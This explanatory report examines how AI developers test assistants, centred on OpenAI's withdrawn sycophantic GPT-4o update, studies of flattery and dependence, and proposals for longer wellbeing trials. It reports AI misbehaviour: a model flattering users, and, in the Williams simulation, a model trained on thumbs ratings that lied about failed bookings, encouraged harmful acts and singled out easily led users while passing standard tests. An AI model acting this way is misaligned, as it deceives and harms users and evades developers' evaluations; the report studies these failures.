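Platforms argue that their data are sensitive and that researchers might mishandle them. Cambridge Analytica is a fair precedent, since it got its data from an academic. Removing names does not make exposure logs anonymous. Suppose someone knows five videos a colleague has watched, and 1% of users watched each one. If viewing choices were independent, the chance that a random user had watched all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Among a billion users, the colleague would probably be the only match, and the log would reveal everything else he watched. Real choices overlap more than this, so identifying him would take a few more videos.

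The argument is much weaker for public posts. Weller pointed out that platforms sell the same data to paying customers. X offered its posts to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it could hardly call them too sensitive for academics. The argument is also weak for past experiments, because their results are averages over thousands or millions of people. The better objection to sharing those results is commercial, since competitors can learn from them which ideas worked, and spammers can use details of ranking signals to evade them. Regulators could limit this risk by letting researchers analyse the results in a secure room and publish only overall patterns.

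The work required of companies is a real objection too. Engineers have to extract and document data that the company organised for its own use, and new experiments take users and staff away from other tests. Companies might also respond to compulsory disclosure by doing less research on harm, to avoid having to release embarrassing findings. Article 40 alone can't prevent this, because it covers only data that already exist.

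### The United States

American researchers have no comparable federal right. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in the Senate in 2022 and 2023, would have required large platforms to give data to approved researchers, but neither version passed. In January 2026 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X and called it a "secret censorship decision", although the part on researchers concerned posts that were already public. Meta's settlement with the states gives an auditor access to Meta's raw data, but only to check that the company keeps to the terms.

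Researchers outside the EU can request data under Article 40, but only to study risks within the EU. An American team could therefore apply for Instagram's data on teenagers in France, though it would still need Meta's permission for data on teenagers in Ohio.

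## Have AI assistants followed the same pattern?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes answers instead of ranking posts, but its developer must choose among candidate versions much as a platform does, partly based on a short test on users. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that had done well in such a test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

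### The April 2025 update

The version was an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains such updates to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. OpenAI weights each signal, much as a platform weights likes and comments in a ranking formula.

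The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early explanation was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.12 after weighting. The candid answer still wins by 0.08 if only one new signal is added, but the flattering answer wins by 0.04 if both are. A team that tested each change separately would have seen no problem.

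Before launch, OpenAI ran the combined model on standard sets of questions, checked it for safety, had experienced staff chat with it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Results from the question sets and the A/B test looked good, but neither measured sycophancy specifically. Some of the staff who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

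The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

### Did return visits decide the launch?

OpenAI's accounts do not mention whether people came back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users.

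The claim about return visits is credible. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the results it considers in A/B tests, and its spokesperson told the Times that it pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But no public document gives the size of the increase, or how much it counted compared with users' preference for HH's answers. The evidence supports the claim that return visits influenced the decision to launch, but not that they were decisive.

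The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI admitted.

### How closely it matches the feed case

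In both cases, the company gave more weight to a short test of users' reactions than to a warning from staff about something the test did not measure. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

However, OpenAI relied on more than engagement. Critics of feeds often want platforms to ask users what they want instead of inferring it from clicks. A thumbs-up or a side-by-side choice comes close to that, and users chose the flattering version. Explicit ratings can fail in the same way as clicks if people can't tell, when rating an answer, whether it was good for them.

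The other big difference is how quickly users noticed the problem. They complained about HH almost immediately, while the effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change were still in dispute years later. Anyone could see the fault in a single answer and post a screenshot. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

But only the most extreme version was discovered quickly. OpenAI reverted to an update from late March, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, so the milder fault lasted for months after the company knew about it.

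Nobody knows whether HH would have kept its advantage in a longer test, because it was fully available for only about three days. People may tire of flattery, as they did of clickbait, or they may come to rely on it.

### What a model can learn from users' approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tried out training on thumbs in a simulation. They started with a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

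- In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- As a booking assistant, it told users that a failed booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On politics, it agreed strongly with users however extreme their views were.

Not every user rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users being easily led and rewarding bad advice with high ratings. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the other 98% properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, because those tests contained nothing like the cues that triggered the behaviour.

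A developer that looked at average ratings would see only an improvement. The harm is again concentrated in a few users, but here training steers it towards people who will not complain about it.

Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

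The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users easy to exploit. It shows what a model can learn through training if such users exist, but not how many there are or how they would rate an answer in reality. The simulations of feeds that reshape their users' preferences mostly depended on a system that plans many steps ahead, but here rewarding the model for only one or two replies at a time was enough.

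### What flattery does to people

Experiments with real people have tested a milder kind of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had ruled against the writer, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

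The forum's verdict may be wrong, and choosing only such posts means that any disagreement with it counts against the model. Still, half is a high rate. The version of GPT-4o in this comparison dates from November 2024, well before the April update. The update worsened a fault that GPT-4o already had and that other companies' models shared.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards everyone answered questions on seven-point scales. Compared with people whose chatbot criticised them, those with the flattering chatbot:

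- rated themselves about one point more in the right (a 25% difference)
- were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends (10%)
- rated the chatbot's answers as 9% better
- were 13% more likely to say that they would use it again for similar questions

The last two results matter most for product tests. A developer that compared the two chatbots by users' ratings and intention to return would pick the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships. The test would also leave out the people those users would otherwise have apologized to.

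The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. If an even-handed chatbot would have left people midway between the two groups, flattery would account for only half of each difference and criticism for the rest. People also reported what they intended to do only minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The flattering chatbot was at least realistic, since it took users' side about as often as commercial models do.

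The participants did not seem to notice. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. HH was absurd enough for users to mock, but people may never report an assistant to its developers if it merely agrees with them more than it should.

Later work supports these findings. The version of the study published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and still found that one conversation reduced willingness to make amends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five more experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less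 satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. Two members of Cheng's team also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

Warning people about sycophantic AI may not be enough to protect them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared an unlabelled chatbot with versions that carried one of three warnings. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

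### A month with a chatbot

Flattery in a single conversation is very different from the harms that critics attribute to years of social media use. Two research teams have followed people for a month.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint MIT and OpenAI study, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

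The researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, so their results don't show that heavy use causes loneliness. As with teenagers and social media, people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more.

The randomised part of the trial found much less. In the original analysis, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent. The voices changed that time, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the engaging voice, and adjusting for something the treatment affects undoes part of the benefit of randomising. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that voice made no difference.

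The trial could also have missed a modest effect. About 327 people used each type of interface. If the correlation between a person's first and last loneliness scores was about 0.88, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was around 0.1 SD, which is larger than the effect on mood of leaving Facebook. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Most people used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

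*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project on assistants that try to befriend the user. The researchers changed the model's internal activity directly, using a technique called a steering vector. Its strength could be set from −1, where the model is cold and formal, to +1, where it is as warm and personal as the technique can make it, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims of its own experiences.

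They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table gives the difference between people with a relationship-seeking model (above zero on the dial) and people with a relationship-avoiding one (below zero).

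| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session (0–100) | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, 20th session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to +0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to +0.10) |

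A one-session test would have overestimated how much people liked the friendly models. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the formal models rose by 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 points a session. If that trend had stayed linear, the friendly models would have lost their whole advantage by about the 32nd session, roughly six weeks in. That would be the kind of sign reversal platforms found with clickbait, though the trend may well have levelled off first.

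As the appeal of the friendly models faded, people still felt sadder when conversations ended and wanted more AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. If wanting drives return visits, even a month-long retention test could favour a model that people like less over time and that does nothing for their health.

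Some of the evidence for dependence is weaker. Across the whole trial, 23% of people wanted the model more over time while liking it less, but random drift alone might put about a quarter of people in that group, since there were only four possible combinations of rising and falling. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a friendly model instead of a formal one, about one extra person showed this pattern, though the p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test is fairly weak support. Sadness at the end of conversations also rose mainly in the last week, when people knew their access was about to end.

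The wellbeing results are evidence against large average harm. The range for emotional health rules out a loss as big as 0.06 SD, the amount by which leaving Facebook improved mood. However, the experiment compared two kinds of chatbot, so it does not show how either affected people compared with having no chatbot. People who talked about personal matters ended the month 0.06 SD worse in emotional health than people who talked about politics. The personal talkers did no worse than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, while the political talkers did better than that group. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, though people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

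Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was at about 0.28 on the dial. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at 0.5, so companies that follow users' short-term preferences could still make their models more relationship-seeking before those preferences reversed.

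### Where the comparison holds

Kirk's team explicitly compares AI assistants to feeds because developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions. OpenAI's commercial goals strengthen the comparison. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

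Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. The older model may have caused those complaints as much as the newer one did. People used to a flattering assistant will probably rate a candid one lower, just as users who have had a ranked feed for years may judge an unranked feed harshly. A/B tests on existing users would then make it hard for a company to go back to a less flattering assistant.

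Personal memory could make assistants worse than feeds in one respect, because it gives a model the kind of background that Williams's model used to identify its targets. There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect, and in Kirk's trial memory mostly made no difference.

Advertising would add another incentive, because a company that sells adverts beside the answers would earn more from longer conversations, as feeds do. A subscriber pays the same for five minutes a day as for five hours, and the company pays for the computing power behind every extra answer, so subscriptions remove the reason to maximise minutes. But the company still needs people to renew, and the flattering chatbot in Cheng's experiment was the one people said they would return to.

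### Where it breaks down

People mostly come to an assistant with a request, and they can often check the result, for example by running the code it wrote. In Kirk's trial, the friendly models were more engaging but no more helpful, so a company that tested only for helpfulness would have had no reason to make its model friendlier. This protection is weakest for personal advice, where users can't easily tell a good answer from a pleasant one. Such use is no longer rare. A third of the British adults in the trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

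An assistant also has much weaker network effects than a social platform, because a user who gives up ChatGPT while others keep using it loses mainly the tool. Trials that randomise individuals should therefore give a closer estimate of the effect of changing the assistant for everyone.

Some uses may do people good. Fang and colleagues cite earlier, shorter studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and people who discussed politics with Kirk's models had better emotional health. But neither the small fall in loneliness in Fang's trial nor the difference between Kirk's groups comes from randomising people to use a chatbot or not, so the benefit is as unproven as the harm.

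The most useful difference is that AI developers can read users' conversations. People write to chatbots about their despair or delusions, whereas a recommender platform has to survey its users to learn about their mood. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people with these conditions would use ChatGPT anyway, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. But a company can compare the rate between two versions of a model.

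If an update raised the share from 0.07% to 0.08%, that would be 80,000 more people among 800 million users. By the formula used earlier, an A/B test would need about 16 × 0.0007 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.1 million users in each group to detect the increase. If the software that scans the conversations also wrongly flagged another 0.1% of users, the test would need about 2.7 million in each group. A company of OpenAI's size could run a test that large without surveying anyone. The "small number" of users who tried HH was probably far too few, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Monthly averages from a few thousand volunteers cannot confirm or exclude harm that rare.

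Outside researchers can't read these conversations, so they depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish. Lawsuits may reveal more, as they did for social media. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful-death suits, and discovery in such cases could uncover the launch review for HH, including how much HH raised daily return visits.

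## What should tests of AI assistants do differently?

OpenAI had no test that measured flattery before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Developers have since started to score how their models reply in difficult conversations, which partly fixes this. They have measured much less of what happens to the people who read those replies. Platforms' tests of feeds had the same weakness.

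### What developers measure now

Most of the published results appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced two sets of test conversations, one on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) and one on mental health. OpenAI says another language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies that do not break the company's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health.

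Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistant, runs similar tests. *Protecting well-being of users* reports that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than an older model, Opus 4.1, in automated audits of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. In a harder test, where the models took over older conversations about self-harm partway through, Opus 4.1 scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 91%.

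OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as the previous model on user wellbeing. A month earlier, it had reported that its newest models responded worse than older ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed this.

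A model as flattering as the April 2025 update would probably fail such a test today. Reply tests are also quick, and they can catch a bad model before release. But OpenAI builds its test sets from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the scores do not show how often such failures occur in normal use. The scores also do not show whether people who got better replies became less attached to ChatGPT.

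Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) went further by examining real use in a six-month study that also asked users about their lives. In the study, 8% of women's conversations with Claude in spring 2026 contained flattering replies, compared with 2.6% of men's. By September the shares had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*.

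Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that the time they spent with Claude had almost no relationship with their wellbeing. Reported wellbeing was higher among people who said they used AI deliberately and lower among those who felt resigned to it. Participants' sense of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained these declines.

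Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't show how Claude affects people. It had no comparison group of non-users, the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic*. Comparing heavy users with light ones gave misleading results for Facebook, so finding no correlation is only weak reassurance. Anthropic also didn't find lower wellbeing among the heaviest 1% of users. If that means 1% of the sample, the group was about 22 people, and the survey could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

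OpenAI has also published a three-month study of about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, but that study was not randomised either. OpenAI's randomised trial with MIT, described by Fang and colleagues, lasted four weeks.

### Ask about the harm itself

Meta's Project Mercury reportedly found an effect within a week by asking people how they felt. The results of a recent trial of AI assistants also depended on which questions people were asked. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

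Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an assistant. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so a developer worried only about AI companions might never have asked them about loneliness.

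The evidence is suggestive. The loneliness result is only just significant (p = 0.028) in a trial planned to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so the estimated effect of 0.10 SD may be too large. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 and the one-day group under $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates.

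A developer could add questions on loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people to its A/B tests. To measure whether users' beliefs are accurate, it could ask them a question with a known answer after they had discussed the topic with the assistant, and compare how many answered correctly with each version. These answers would in one way be more trustworthy than those in Zhao's trial, because users in an A/B test usually don't know which version they have. People who have given up AI know it and may report the change they expect.

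The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* notes that survey answers are noisy and that frequent questions annoy users, though Pinterest already uses survey answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch. Sample size is a bigger limit, because small effects take more respondents to detect and one new version probably changes loneliness far less than giving up AI altogether does. Surveys therefore make most sense for major changes and for the combined effect of many small ones.

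### Start with people who are new to the product

Switching off X's algorithm did not undo its effect on political views. If assistants also have lasting effects, a trial that takes assistants away from users will miss some of the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily time on ChatGPT made no difference. An effect that builds up over months would produce this pattern, but so would differences in character between early and late adopters.

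A developer could separate these explanations by assigning people to versions of an assistant when they open their accounts and following them from then on. Zhao's team objects that experiments on new adopters will get harder as non-users become scarce, and that trials that take AI away may be increasingly necessary. New adopters may also respond differently from people who already rely on an assistant.

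But everyone is new to a new feature. OpenAI added always-on agents called "dots" to the Astra system card on 29 September, less than four weeks after the model's release. Someone who has typed questions into ChatGPT for three years has no experience with an always-on agent. If a company gives such a feature to a random half of the people who ask for it and makes the others wait three months, it gets a clean comparison of the two groups from the first day.

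The drawback is that people who have to wait may go to a competitor, which hurts the company and makes the result less clear. If 40% of them did so (an invented figure) and found a similar product, the measured effect would shrink to 60% of the true one, and the trial would need about 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people.

### Report on the people most at risk

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. That is 1.2 million of 800 million users. If a new model raised the share by a tenth, to 0.165%, a test would need about 1.1 million users in each group to detect the change.

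For feeds, Moehring and colleagues suggest running smaller tests that include extra people from the groups most likely to come to harm, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. If the heaviest 1% of ChatGPT users account for a fifth of all attached users, about 3% of these heavy users would be attached. A test on them alone could then detect a rise to 3.3% with about 52,000 people in each group.

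This works only if the developer chooses the right groups. Neither Zhao's trial nor Anthropic's survey found that heavier users fared worse, so hours of use may be a poor guide to who is vulnerable. Developers could also test models on simulated users who are easily influenced, as Williams and colleagues did.

A company that checks many groups will also find some apparent harm by chance, so it should name the groups beforehand.

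The serious objection to testing on users in distress is ethical. To find them, a company has to scan private conversations and make inferences about users' mental health. Assigning them to a version that may harm them would be worse, as the TikTok holdout shows. A trial on vulnerable people needs the consent and oversight that medical trials have.

### Keep a few comparisons running for a year

Changes to quality signals on YouTube and Facebook showed their lasting effect only after months or years. Moehring and colleagues, writing for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, propose that platforms always have a long experiment under way:

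1. Each year the platform starts a new holdout group and freezes that group's version of the product for at least 12 months.
2. The group still receives changes that are meant only to reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, as long as they do not increase engagement or revenue.
3. The platform compares the holdout with everyone else on retention after 1, 6 and 12 months, on surveys of users' experiences, and on measures of wider harm or benefit such as wellbeing and conflict.
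4. It publishes the overall results, and an independent auditor checks the experiment every year.

The audit matters because a company could neglect the frozen version, for instance by not retraining its models, which would make the current product look better. Companies could keep individual product changes secret, since the results would show only their combined effect over a year.

Such a holdout mixes the effects of many changes, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The problem is worse for assistants than for feeds. By 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI had added two more models to the system card. A year-long holdout would compare an old assistant with several successive new ones, most of which would be out of use by the time the result arrived.

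The combined effect is still worth knowing, since small harms can add up. The proposal's exemption for safety changes is harder to apply to assistants than to feeds. A platform can add a filter for suicide content to a frozen feed, but OpenAI trained Astra's new protections for teenagers into the model itself, so a holdout group could get them only by switching to the new model.

A developer could avoid some of this by holding one property constant instead of freezing the model. It might randomly give 0.1% of users a version with memory switched off, or one with a neutral tone, and keep that difference through every upgrade. The holdout group would still get each improvement in ability and safety, and the treatment would stay roughly the same all year. However, the developer would have to prepare and check two versions of every model, and the method can't show broader effects, such as whether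 a year of better models made people lonelier.

Large developers have enough users to run such holdouts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concedes that holdouts are a heavy burden for small platforms and that only a limited number can run at once. It also reports that most platforms run no holdouts longer than a quarter.

Even a few long experiments would show whether developers' quick tests predict long-term effects on users. A score for emotional reliance is in effect a surrogate metric, because developers hope that models with better scores will leave fewer people dependent. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that a company cannot validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments, and that a surrogate tends to work only for changes like those used to develop it. So a link between reply scores and loneliness that held for typed chats might not hold for voice or always-on agents.

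### Let whole groups switch together

The students in Bursztyn's experiment put very different prices on leaving TikTok by themselves and leaving it together. Assistants have weaker network effects, but Zhao's trial suggests one way their users might affect other people. When someone who has given up ChatGPT asks a colleague for help, the colleague also has a conversation, but the trial measures only the person who asked.

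Suppose each person who gives up AI asks others for help one extra time a week. A trial on scattered individuals would record one extra conversation per person. If a whole office gave up AI, each person would on average ask once and be asked once, making two extra conversations, so the individual trial would have found half the gain. The error could also go the other way. A student who gives up an assistant may fall behind only because her classmates keep theirs.

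A developer or a school system could deal with both problems by randomising whole schools or workplaces. Some organisations buy assistants for all their staff, which makes this easier to arrange than for a social network. The trial would need a much larger sample, about 11 times larger in the earlier example with schools of 500 students, and people would still use their own accounts at home. The larger sample is worthwhile for outcomes that depend on other people, such as loneliness and learning. For a fault in the model's answers, such as flattery, a trial on individuals is probably good enough.

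### Promise to publish before the results are in

Outsiders still don't know how many studies like Project Mercury Meta has run. A developer could prevent this doubt by registering each study of users' wellbeing before it starts and promising to publish the result by a fixed date. Readers could then see whether a null result or a finding of harm had gone unpublished.

Anthropic published its finding that young users felt less capable, which it could easily have left out. But nobody outside the company reviewed the study, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has announced a pilot programme to give outside researchers access to usage data, with privacy safeguards, and is preparing a study of young people that will include non-users.

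Outsiders can already run some trials without permission. Zhao's team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. But only OpenAI can randomly assign ChatGPT users to two versions of its model without telling them which they have. If a developer let independent teams design such tests and choose which outcomes to measure, the teams would still depend on the company's goodwill, as the academics in the 2020 election project did.

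A compulsory rule would reduce that dependence, but it could lead companies to stop asking awkward questions. To address this, Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to measure harms to at-risk groups and publish the results. They recommend this only outside the United States, because companies' free speech rights might block it there.

### Where short tests are good enough

The objections to these changes are that short tests usually agree with long ones, as Netflix's experiments and the experts at Sigerson's workshop suggest, and that slower launches keep improvements from users. The first objection has good support for ordinary product changes and business metrics such as visits and viewing time. It is also plausible for tasks whose results users can check immediately, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't.

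There is much less evidence on how assistants affect people, but what exists suggests that short tests can miss later changes. In Kirk's trial, the friendly models lost most of their lead in engagement ratings within a month. In Zhao's trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt no more competent or independent than the others at the end of that period, but two weeks later they scored 0.18 SD higher on both measures. They were also less lonely than the others, and that gap grew from 0.10 to 0.16 SD, though the growth could be due to chance. Nobody has published a comparison of short and long tests for rare crises such as psychosis.

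The objection about delay is stronger when the product helps people. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a Chinese study in which severely lonely students became less lonely after one, three and five months of talking to Replika, a companion chatbot. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that followed 2,149 adults for a year and linked turning to chatbots with more loneliness, but it did not randomise anyone. OpenAI's October 2025 update is a clearer case, because it scored much better on mental health and delaying it by a year would have left vulnerable people with the worse model.

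Most of these recommendations do not require companies to delay updates. A company can launch an update to nearly everyone after a short test while keeping a small group on the old version, and the Knight-Georgetown proposal would allow that group to receive urgent safety fixes. If the update causes harm slowly, though, nearly everyone will already have it by the time a comparison with the small group reveals the problem.
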